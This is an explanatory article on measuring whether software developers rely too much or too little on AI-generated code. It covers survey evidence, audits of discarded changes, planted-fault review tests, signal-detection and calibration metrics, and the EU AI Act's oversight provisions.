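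In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 41.8% of reviewers said they want evidence that a known person will maintain AI code before they review it, and 32.2% look for an explicit statement of ownership. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions* also argue that review improves when a team doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. That is plausible, but it is their opinion and not a measured effect.

Ownership doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *3100 Opinions* found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had used the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had a similarly limited review. That developer has good reason to be careful, but if they gave the agent a mistaken instruction, they will probably make the same mistake when judging the code.

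What people are accountable for also matters. The students were accountable for their overall accuracy, so rejecting good directives would also have counted against them. In a company that blames developers only for outages, more accountability could reduce false acceptances but increase false discards.

### More code to review

Kaufman and Murali's participants had a single assertion to consider and no other tasks, whereas reviewers at work have a queue of pull requests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% said the increase was moderate or significant.

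*3100 Opinions* is based on blog posts, articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners discuss code review. The researchers used a language model to label a random sample of 3,100, then built a theory of cause and effect from the labels, largely by hand. According to this theory, a heavier review load makes reviewers read less deeply, partly because they have less time and partly because reviewing so much code is tiring. Polished AI code makes this worse, since reviewers are more likely to skim code that looks professional.

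The researchers present these arguments as claims to test. People who write about AI online are more likely to be early adopters or to have something to sell, and AI may have written some of the documents. There is also evidence that reviewers don't always put less work into AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers did 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code.

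Time pressure can lead reviewers to reject sound code instead of accepting faulty code. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 changes a week, of which 10% are faulty, and has time to read only 20. Merging the rest unread would let in two faulty changes on average, while closing them unread would discard 18 sound ones. A company team with a deadline will probably merge them, but a volunteer maintainer who receives code from strangers has little reason to.

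The second reaction may already be happening in open source. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of those contributions were probably poor, so the decline doesn't show how much sound code was lost. In the survey itself, 25.9% of respondents called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

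### Students, online workers and professionals

Students and paid online workers are easier to recruit than professional developers, but they usually haven't seen the code before. A professional who has worked on an online shop for five years might know that it rounds tax per item, and spot at a glance that an agent's change doesn't. Such knowledge improves discrimination, so it should reduce both errors. But experts can give good advice too little weight, as Logg's national security professionals did, which would increase false discards.

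Professionals say they are careful. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners from 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable using AI-generated code in production without human review. A minority said they would, and a smaller group said they would only for non-critical tasks.

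This is weak evidence of what developers do, because the question asked what they would be comfortable with, and most of them know which answer sounds responsible. "Human review" could also mean anything from a careful reading to a quick look before merging.

Other answers in the survey sound less cautious. About half of the respondents said they often or very often turn to an AI before documentation or colleagues. A clear majority said they often ignore coworkers or meetings and trust an AI to complete their work. A developer who asks only the AI has fewer chances to discover a mistake, though these habits don't show that anyone accepts faulty code.

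The survey also shows how much self-reports can depend on the question. On most items about addiction-like behaviour, more than half the respondents chose "often" or "very often". Yet when asked what would happen if the tools were unavailable one day, 35 of the 119 said it would make little or no difference, and only a few described an emotional reaction.

The survey only partly avoids the problem with online workers. The researchers screened respondents for software experience, but they recruited mainly through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The largest group, 28.6%, were data scientists, whose code may never go into a product.

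### What holds up, and what field data miss

Several of the laboratory findings have held up with professionals, so these differences don't justify dismissing the laboratory work. Most of Kaufman and Murali's participants were professional developers, airline pilots followed false warnings, and radiologists and security staff missed rare targets. In the Microsoft label study, the author's job title swayed professional engineers. The effects may differ in size in ordinary work, but people don't seem to lose the underlying tendencies when they are paid to do the job.

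Field data also have a serious weakness, because developers choose what to give the AI. One team might give its agent only routine work and discard 10% of the resulting changes, of which 2% are faulty. Another might give its agent difficult work and discard 25% of the changes, of which 30% are faulty. The second team appears more distrustful, but it may not have discarded any sound code, while the first must have discarded at least eight sound changes out of every 100 the agent produced.

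Developers who distrust AI most may not appear in the discard figures, because they never ask it for code. Field data therefore probably understate aversion among developers as a whole, whereas an experiment can measure these developers' reactions by giving them a suggestion whether they want one or not. Field data can also understate false acceptances, because a fault is counted only after someone finds it.

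METR's productivity trial avoided this problem by assigning AI use at random, but many developers now refuse to work without AI, so those who would agree to such a trial today may be unusually indifferent to AI or unusually sceptical of it.

Field results can also depend on how researchers classify their data. In *3100 Opinions*, agents' pull requests received more independent review than human ones if the developer who had used the agent counted as a reviewer, but less if that developer counted as the author. Both choices are defensible, because the developer asked for the code but didn't write it.

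## How to detect whether developers rely on AI code too much or too little

A team that looks only at its ordinary records will find many of its false acceptances (faulty code it kept) but almost none of its false discards (sound code it threw away). The team usually finds out about faulty code eventually, because a test fails or a customer complains. But nobody runs a deleted change again, so nobody learns that it would have worked.

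Suppose the developers at the online shop receive 1,000 changes from AI tools, keep 600 and discard 400. Over the following months, 30 of the kept changes turn out to be faulty. The shop's records don't show how many of the discarded changes were faulty. The AI's fault rate could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if the developers discarded 400 good changes, to 43%, if every change they discarded was faulty.

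### Why the usual metrics don't help

Many companies already track how often developers accept AI code, but as Raees and Papangelis point out, agreement with an AI doesn't show whether people were right to agree. The shop's acceptance rate, for example, is 60% in both cases above. A rising rate is just as ambiguous, since the code may have improved or the developers may have stopped reading it.

Decision times have the same problem. A developer who accepts a change in ten seconds may have skimmed it, or may have seen it pass a good test suite. One who takes twenty minutes may be checking carefully or may be lost in unfamiliar code.

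Edit distance measures how much developers change AI code before using it. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) use a version called the preserved ratio, which is one minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. Changing `if quantity > 10:` to `if quantity >= 10:` gives a preserved ratio of 94%, even if the original line was wrong. They acknowledge that a developer may also discard a correct suggestion after thinking of a better approach, or accept an incorrect one and fix it later.

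*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how some studies of AI advice compare the results of people using AI with those of people working alone. This comparison shows whether the AI helps overall, but a team that benefits could still be discarding half of the AI's good code.

Surveys of trust can't establish whether developers rely on AI code too much or too little. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 93.4% of respondents used AI several times a day, but fewer than half mostly trusted its unmodified code. These figures could result from either reckless use or careful checking.

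To separate the two errors, a team has to find out whether the code was sound, including the code it threw away.

### Running the discarded code

The most direct way to find false discards is to go back and test a sample of them:

1. Save every AI change when the developer decides about it, along with the instruction, the version of the codebase it was written for and the reason for the decision.
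2. Wait until somebody has completed the task in another way and written tests for it.
3. Draw random samples of both discarded and kept changes.
4. Restore the old codebase, apply each change in its original form and run the later tests.
5. Mix the two samples and give them to a reviewer who doesn't know which changes the developers kept.

The last step matters because a reviewer who knows that a colleague deleted a change will probably look for a reason to agree. The kept changes also have to be shown in their original form, since later repairs would reveal which changes were kept. Ideally, the reviewer comes from another team and won't recognise the version customers now use.

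The discarded code may fail the later tests even if it behaves correctly. Suppose the team eventually wrote its own tax function, `round_line_tax`, and tests that call it by name. A discarded change that rounds tax correctly in a function with a different name would fail all of them. The reviewer therefore has to check whether each failure was caused by wrong behaviour or only by a different name.

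Weak tests cause the opposite problem, and the error can be very large. With the cost model's h (faults caught) and r (sound changes wrongly rejected), the true share of sound changes in a sample is:

(share that passed − (1 − h)) ÷ (h − r)

Suppose 60 of 100 discarded changes pass the tests. With the good test suite from the cost model (h = 0.9, r = 0.02), about 57 of the 100 are sound. If the tests catch only half of the faults, about 21 are sound, and most of the changes that passed are faulty. In that case, an auditor who assumed that all 60 were sound would accuse a fairly careful team of throwing away good code.

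Some discards never get tests because the team abandoned the task. The reviewer can still judge these by reading the code, but reading is a much weaker check, so it makes sense to report them separately. Other discards never enter the log because the developer closed the tool before it saved anything. The audit should also leave out discards unrelated to faults, such as spare versions, duplicates and cancelled features.

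### Planting faults in code review

A team can also give reviewers code changes whose quality it already knows and see what they do with them. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. With threat image projection, the X-ray system inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test.

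In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of these tests at a European airport, covering about 1.2 million test images and 728 screeners. The system aimed to add a test image to 2.9% of bags. To check whether the results reflected screeners' ability to catch real prohibited items, they compared them with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose hit rate on the test images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item.

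The test images therefore identified the better screeners to some extent, but screeners caught a larger share of them than of real threats. One reason may be that some images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 of the images to 83 screeners and found that about one in six had visible flaws, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small; they estimate that without badly aligned items, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

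For code, the procedure could look like this:

1. Take an AI change that the team knows to be sound and make a second copy with a realistic fault, such as a wrong boundary or a missing permission check.
2. Write a hidden test that fails on the faulty copy and passes on the sound one.
3. Choose one copy at random and send it to a reviewer as an ordinary pull request.
4. Record the decision and whether the reviewer found the planted fault, then tell them that it was a test.

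The sound copies are essential because, without them, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so their data can't be used to measure both errors. They suggest that airports could fix this by using whole prerecorded bags, some of them harmless. Hofer, in research funded by Zurich Airport, recommends measures such as d′ over the hit rate alone.

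A planted fault must never reach customers. The safest approach is to have the merge system check a list of planted changes, so that approving one ends the test without merging anything. A named person should close any test still open after a few days. The planted change should stay in a separate branch that the team deletes afterwards, because other developers, or coding agents that read the repository, might copy code from it.

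Reviewers should know about the programme, as the airport screeners did. Knowing may make them more alert, and so will the extra faults if people miss more faults when faults are rare. Greater alertness is one of the benefits for an airport, but it means an audit may overstate how many faults reviewers catch when nobody is testing them.

A bigger problem is the number of tests needed to compare individuals. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first impression. In the last half-year they needed 189, because most screeners had become so good at spotting the images that their scores hardly differed. If a low score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which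 took an average of 214 images.

If a code reviewer saw 20 AI changes a week and 2.9% of them contained planted faults, the reviewer would need more than three years to see 100 planted faults. Ten such reviewers together would need about four months. Planted faults are therefore practical for measuring a team but not for ranking its members.

They also measure only what happens in review, so they miss changes that developers discard earlier, like the tax change at the online shop.

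### Hiding or swapping the source label

The label experiments described earlier used artificial reviews, but a team can run a similar comparison on its own code. For each AI-written change, a script randomly shows or hides the usual source label. The team later determines which changes were sound and compares how often reviewers approved faulty changes and rejected sound ones with and without the label. To swap labels, the script would also label some human-written changes as AI-written.

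If reviewers discard sound code more often when it is labelled as AI-written, distrust of AI is probably part of the reason. If they discard it equally often with and without the label, the team may instead have a strict or unreliable review process. But if nearly all the team's code comes from AI, reviewers will assume that unlabelled code does too, and hiding the label will change little.

Hiding labels is fairly harmless as long as the company's rules don't require disclosure. Swapping them is riskier, because a colleague might get the blame for an AI's bad code. The team should reveal the true source straight after the decision and keep the results out of performance reviews.

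The comparison needs about 290 sound changes with the label and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share that developers discard. A small team would take years to collect that many, and the AI would have changed several times by then.

### Asking developers for a probability

None of these procedures shows what developers believed when they made the decision. To find out, the team can ask them for a numerical estimate of the chance that the change does what the task requires. They have to answer before the outcome is known and before they see any test results that would reveal it.

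The table gives invented answers from one developer, along with what the team later found.

| Developer's estimate that a change was sound | Number of changes | Changes that were sound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| 70% | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| 40% | 20 | 12 (60%) |

A reliability curve plots the estimates on the horizontal axis and the actual shares on the vertical axis. If a developer were calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here all three points lie above it, so the developer trusts the code too little, especially the code they rate lowest. Points below the diagonal would mean too much trust.

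The Brier score combines the errors into one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 if the change was sound and 0 if it was faulty, so lower scores are better. This developer scores 0.128. Someone who always answered 84%, the overall share of sound changes, would score 0.134. The developer's skill score is 1 − 0.128/0.134, or about 0.05, which is barely better than always giving the average. Accurate estimates for the same three groups (96%, 80% and 60%) would raise the skill score to about 0.14.

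The comparison with the average is important when faults are rare. If 5% of changes are faulty, a developer who always gives a 95% chance that the change is correct gets a Brier score of 0.048, which looks good, without reading any code.

Bad calibration doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In the cost model with 20 hours per fault, it makes sense to merge a change without further checks if its risk of being faulty is below 15%. The developer would merge the first group and discard the other two, just as they would with accurate estimates. If a fault takes up only 10 hours, the limit rises to 25%. The developer would then wrongly discard the middle group, because they think 30% of it is faulty when only 20% is.

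This method also needs outcomes for discarded changes. If the team scores only the code that developers kept, it will have hardly any data for low estimates, where excessive distrust is most likely to appear. Asking for a number may also make developers check more carefully than usual. If managers use the answers to judge them, developers may give whatever number seems safest.

### A worked audit

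Suppose the online shop goes back to its 1,000 changes and audits a random sample of 100 kept changes and 100 discarded ones. It finds that five of the kept changes are faulty and 60 of the discarded ones are sound. Scaling these up to 600 kept and 400 discarded changes gives:

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 570 | 240 | 810 |
| **Faulty** | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

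The AI's fault rate is 19%. The developers discarded 160 of the 190 faulty changes (84%) and 240 of the 810 sound ones (30%).

The developers discarded twice as much code as was faulty, and most of what they discarded would have worked. Whether they distrusted AI too much depends on how much harm the faults would have done, so the next step is to work out what their behaviour implies about that harm.

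With discarded faults as hits and discarded sound changes as false alarms, the earlier formulas give:

- d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.30) ≈ 1.54
- c = −½ [z(0.84) + z(0.30)] ≈ −0.23

The developers can tell sound code from faulty code fairly well, and the negative c means they lean towards discarding code. If sound and faulty code follow bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at the developers' threshold is exp(d′ × c), or about 0.70, so they discard a change when its warning signs are at least 0.7 times as common in faulty code as in sound code.

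The odds that a change is sound are 810 to 190, or 4.26 to 1. By the earlier formula, a threshold of 0.70 is best only if accepting a faulty change is about six times (4.26 ÷ 0.70) as bad as discarding a sound one. The developers act as if this were so, though they may never have thought about it in these terms.

In the cost model, that ratio is 5.7 when a fault takes up 20 hours, so the shop's developers have nearly the ideal threshold. If a fault takes up 100 hours, the ratio is about 13, and they should discard more. If it takes up 10 hours, the ratio is 3, and they discard too much. The audit doesn't measure how many hours a fault takes up, so it can't show on its own which of these conclusions is right.

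#### How certain is the result?

Finding 60 sound changes in a sample of 100 discards means the true share among all discards is probably between 50% and 69%. Over that range, the implied cost ratio varies only from about 5 to 7.

The five faulty changes among the kept ones matter much more. The true share of faulty changes in kept code is probably between 2% and 11%, which gives a cost ratio from about 3.5 to 12. An auditor with time for more reviews should review more of the kept code. If a sample of 300 kept changes contained 15 faulty ones, the range for the cost ratio would narrow to about 4 to 9.

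The result also assumes that the audit correctly identified every fault. If the audit relied only on the good test suite from the cost model, correcting for the suite's mistakes would raise the implied ratio from about 6 to nearly 8.

A single ratio for the whole team can also be misleading. Developers who are strict with payment code and relaxed about internal scripts may have the right threshold for each, but the combined ratio doesn't reflect either one. Ideally, the team would audit the two kinds of code separately, which takes twice as many reviews.

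### Showing the AI's confidence in the editor

A tool could help developers judge each AI suggestion as it appears by showing how likely the suggestion is to be right. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability, so the tool can average these probabilities into a confidence score.

Koohestani and colleagues tested whether this works at scale, using a small completion model from JetBrains, which makes code editors. They analysed 24.8 million suggestions that users saw in the first half of 2025. Users accepted 26% of them. The raw confidence scores were much too high and differed from the actual acceptance rate by about 30 percentage points on average. A standard statistical correction reduced this gap to about 9 points.

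Even the corrected scores did not help predict which suggestions developers would accept. Their skill score was −0.015, slightly worse than assuming that every suggestion had a 26% chance of being accepted. Adjusting the scores for each user raised the skill score to 0.020, only slightly better than that assumption.

Confidence may predict whether code is correct better than it predicts whether developers will accept it. The researchers note that earlier studies found higher skill scores when confidence was used to predict whether code passed its tests. Predicting correctness would also be more useful, because a display that learns from acceptance can reinforce a developer's mistakes. If a developer habitually rejects sound database code, a personalised tool will learn to show low confidence in such code, and the developer will take this as proof that they were right.

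The researchers also interviewed developers, who preferred explanations to numbers and wanted to set their own thresholds. In a survey, 153 professionals typically rated two colour-coded designs only 3 out of 5 for usefulness. When they had to choose, 51% preferred highlighting on code that the AI had written on request, 37% preferred a signal on completions and 11.5% wanted neither. Respondents saw only still pictures, so the survey doesn't show whether either design would improve decisions. The model was also far smaller than the ones behind today's coding agents.

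### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance by how much work a person hands over to an AI. Their software records a developer's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and divides the session into steps. A language model then estimates how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If n is the actual number of steps and m the estimated number without AI, the offloading score is:

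(m − n) ÷ m

A developer who finishes in 12 steps and would have needed 20 on their own gets a score of 0.4.

To test the measure, the researchers had 40 experienced freelance developers build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group, at 15.2% compared with 5.2%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). With 20 people in each group, this isn't strong evidence that the new measure is better than the share of AI code.

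The score alone doesn't show whether anyone relied on AI too much, so Padmakumar and colleagues compared it with how well developers could answer ten questions about their own program. The overall correlation was weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of people, about 30% of the total, who had relied heavily on AI but still understood their code. Some of them had used the AI to learn how to build features they couldn't have built alone. The stronger figure is hard to interpret because the researchers chose whom to leave out after seeing the results.

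A more basic limitation is that the measure doesn't identify under-reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues treat only over-reliance as a risk, because they think using AI is more likely to harm a developer's understanding of the code than to improve it. That is reasonable if understanding is the goal, and they say other goals would need other standards. But a developer who asks for sound code, deletes it and writes everything by hand saves hardly any steps and so gets a score near zero. A company that used the score as a safety measure would count this developer among its best. The score also doesn't depend on whether the code works, so it could supplement an audit but not replace one.

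### Gaming the measures and monitoring staff

Any of these measures can become useless once people's pay depends on it. If a company rewards a high acceptance rate, developers can accept suggestions and delete them a minute later. If it counts false discards against people, they may stop logging what they discard. Reporting both errors together makes the measures harder to game, since a reviewer who rejects everything to catch the planted faults will also reject all the sound copies.

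Developers also have good reasons to object to keystroke logging and screenshots, which could capture private messages and passwords. Saving a copy of each AI change is fairly unobtrusive. Sampling changes and reporting results only for the whole team would answer the main question with much less intrusion.

The EU's AI Act may impose strict rules on AI systems that monitor or evaluate workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that monitoring alone is enough for a system to count as high-risk, and that "performance" includes the quality of someone's work. An AI tool that scored each developer's reliance for a manager would probably count as high-risk. The draft exempts systems that support workers by flagging possible problems only to them, provided the systems aren't designed to make people work harder, so a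 reliance score that only the developer could see might be exempt. A manual audit with a spreadsheet would probably also avoid the strict rules, because they apply to AI systems, but privacy and employment law would still matter.

Small teams have too little data for a precise estimate. A team that discards 20 AI changes a month could examine all of them, but if 12 turned out to be sound, the long-run share of discarded changes that are sound could still be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The team will probably learn more by discussing the 20 changes one by one than by calculating d′. It could pool several months of data, but only if the AI and the type of work stayed much the same.

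### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act focuses more on over-reliance than on under-reliance. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, requires high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which it calls automation bias. It doesn't mention algorithm aversion or any other form of excessive distrust. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, but the article doesn't require anyone to check whether they were right to do so.

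The AI Act's emphasis on over-reliance is understandable in a law about safety and fundamental rights, since a wrongly accepted decision can harm someone outside the company. But ignoring a good output can also do harm, for example if a doctor dismisses a correct warning. A duty to make people aware of automation bias may also achieve little, because general warnings have had weak effects in experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

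Article 14 doesn't apply to ordinary coding tools. It covers only high-risk systems, which are either part of certain regulated products or intended for one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act. The Commission's draft describes that list as exhaustive, and writing software isn't on it. A coding assistant could become high-risk if its supplier also intended it to evaluate the developers who use it. If developers use an ordinary assistant to write a high-risk system, such as software that decides who gets a loan, the oversight rules apply to the loan software.

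The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet either, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will apply to the uses in the annex from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

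### What to do with the results

If an audit finds that developers often accept faulty code and often reject sound code, they need better tests, smaller changes or clearer requirements to tell the two apart. If each fault takes up 100 hours, the team in the worked audit loses about 4,470 hours per 1,000 changes compared with perfect decisions. An ideal threshold would reduce that loss to about 3,930 hours. Tests that raised d′ from 1.54 to 2.5 would reduce it to about 2,000, not counting the time spent writing them.

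If developers can tell sound code from faulty code but their implied cost ratio doesn't match the real one, the team should set different thresholds for different tasks. With the d′ and fault rate from the audit, when a fault takes up 100 hours, developers should discard about half of the sound changes to catch 93% of the faulty ones. For an internal tool where a fault takes up 10 hours, they should discard only 16% of the sound changes and accept catching 71% of the faulty ones. The team could, for example, require a second reviewer for payment code and let developers merge changes to internal tools as soon as the tests pass.

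If a reliability curve lies well away from the diagonal, the team can give developers better information by showing them the AI's measured fault rates for each kind of task. If labelling code as AI-written makes reviewers discard sound code, the team could hide the label until they have given a first opinion. It could also name a person who will answer for each AI change, in case reviewers are worried that nobody is responsible for the code.

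Sometimes the right response is to change nothing, as at the shop if a fault takes up 20 hours. For low-stakes work, it may also not be worth repeating an audit. Reviewing 200 changes at half an hour each takes 100 hours, but if a fault takes up 10 hours, correcting the threshold would save only about 80 hours per 1,000 changes.

For more serious work, the team should remeasure the fault rates whenever it adopts a new model, starting with the tasks where a fault would do the most harm. Until it has the new results, it should treat the old rates as a rough guide.
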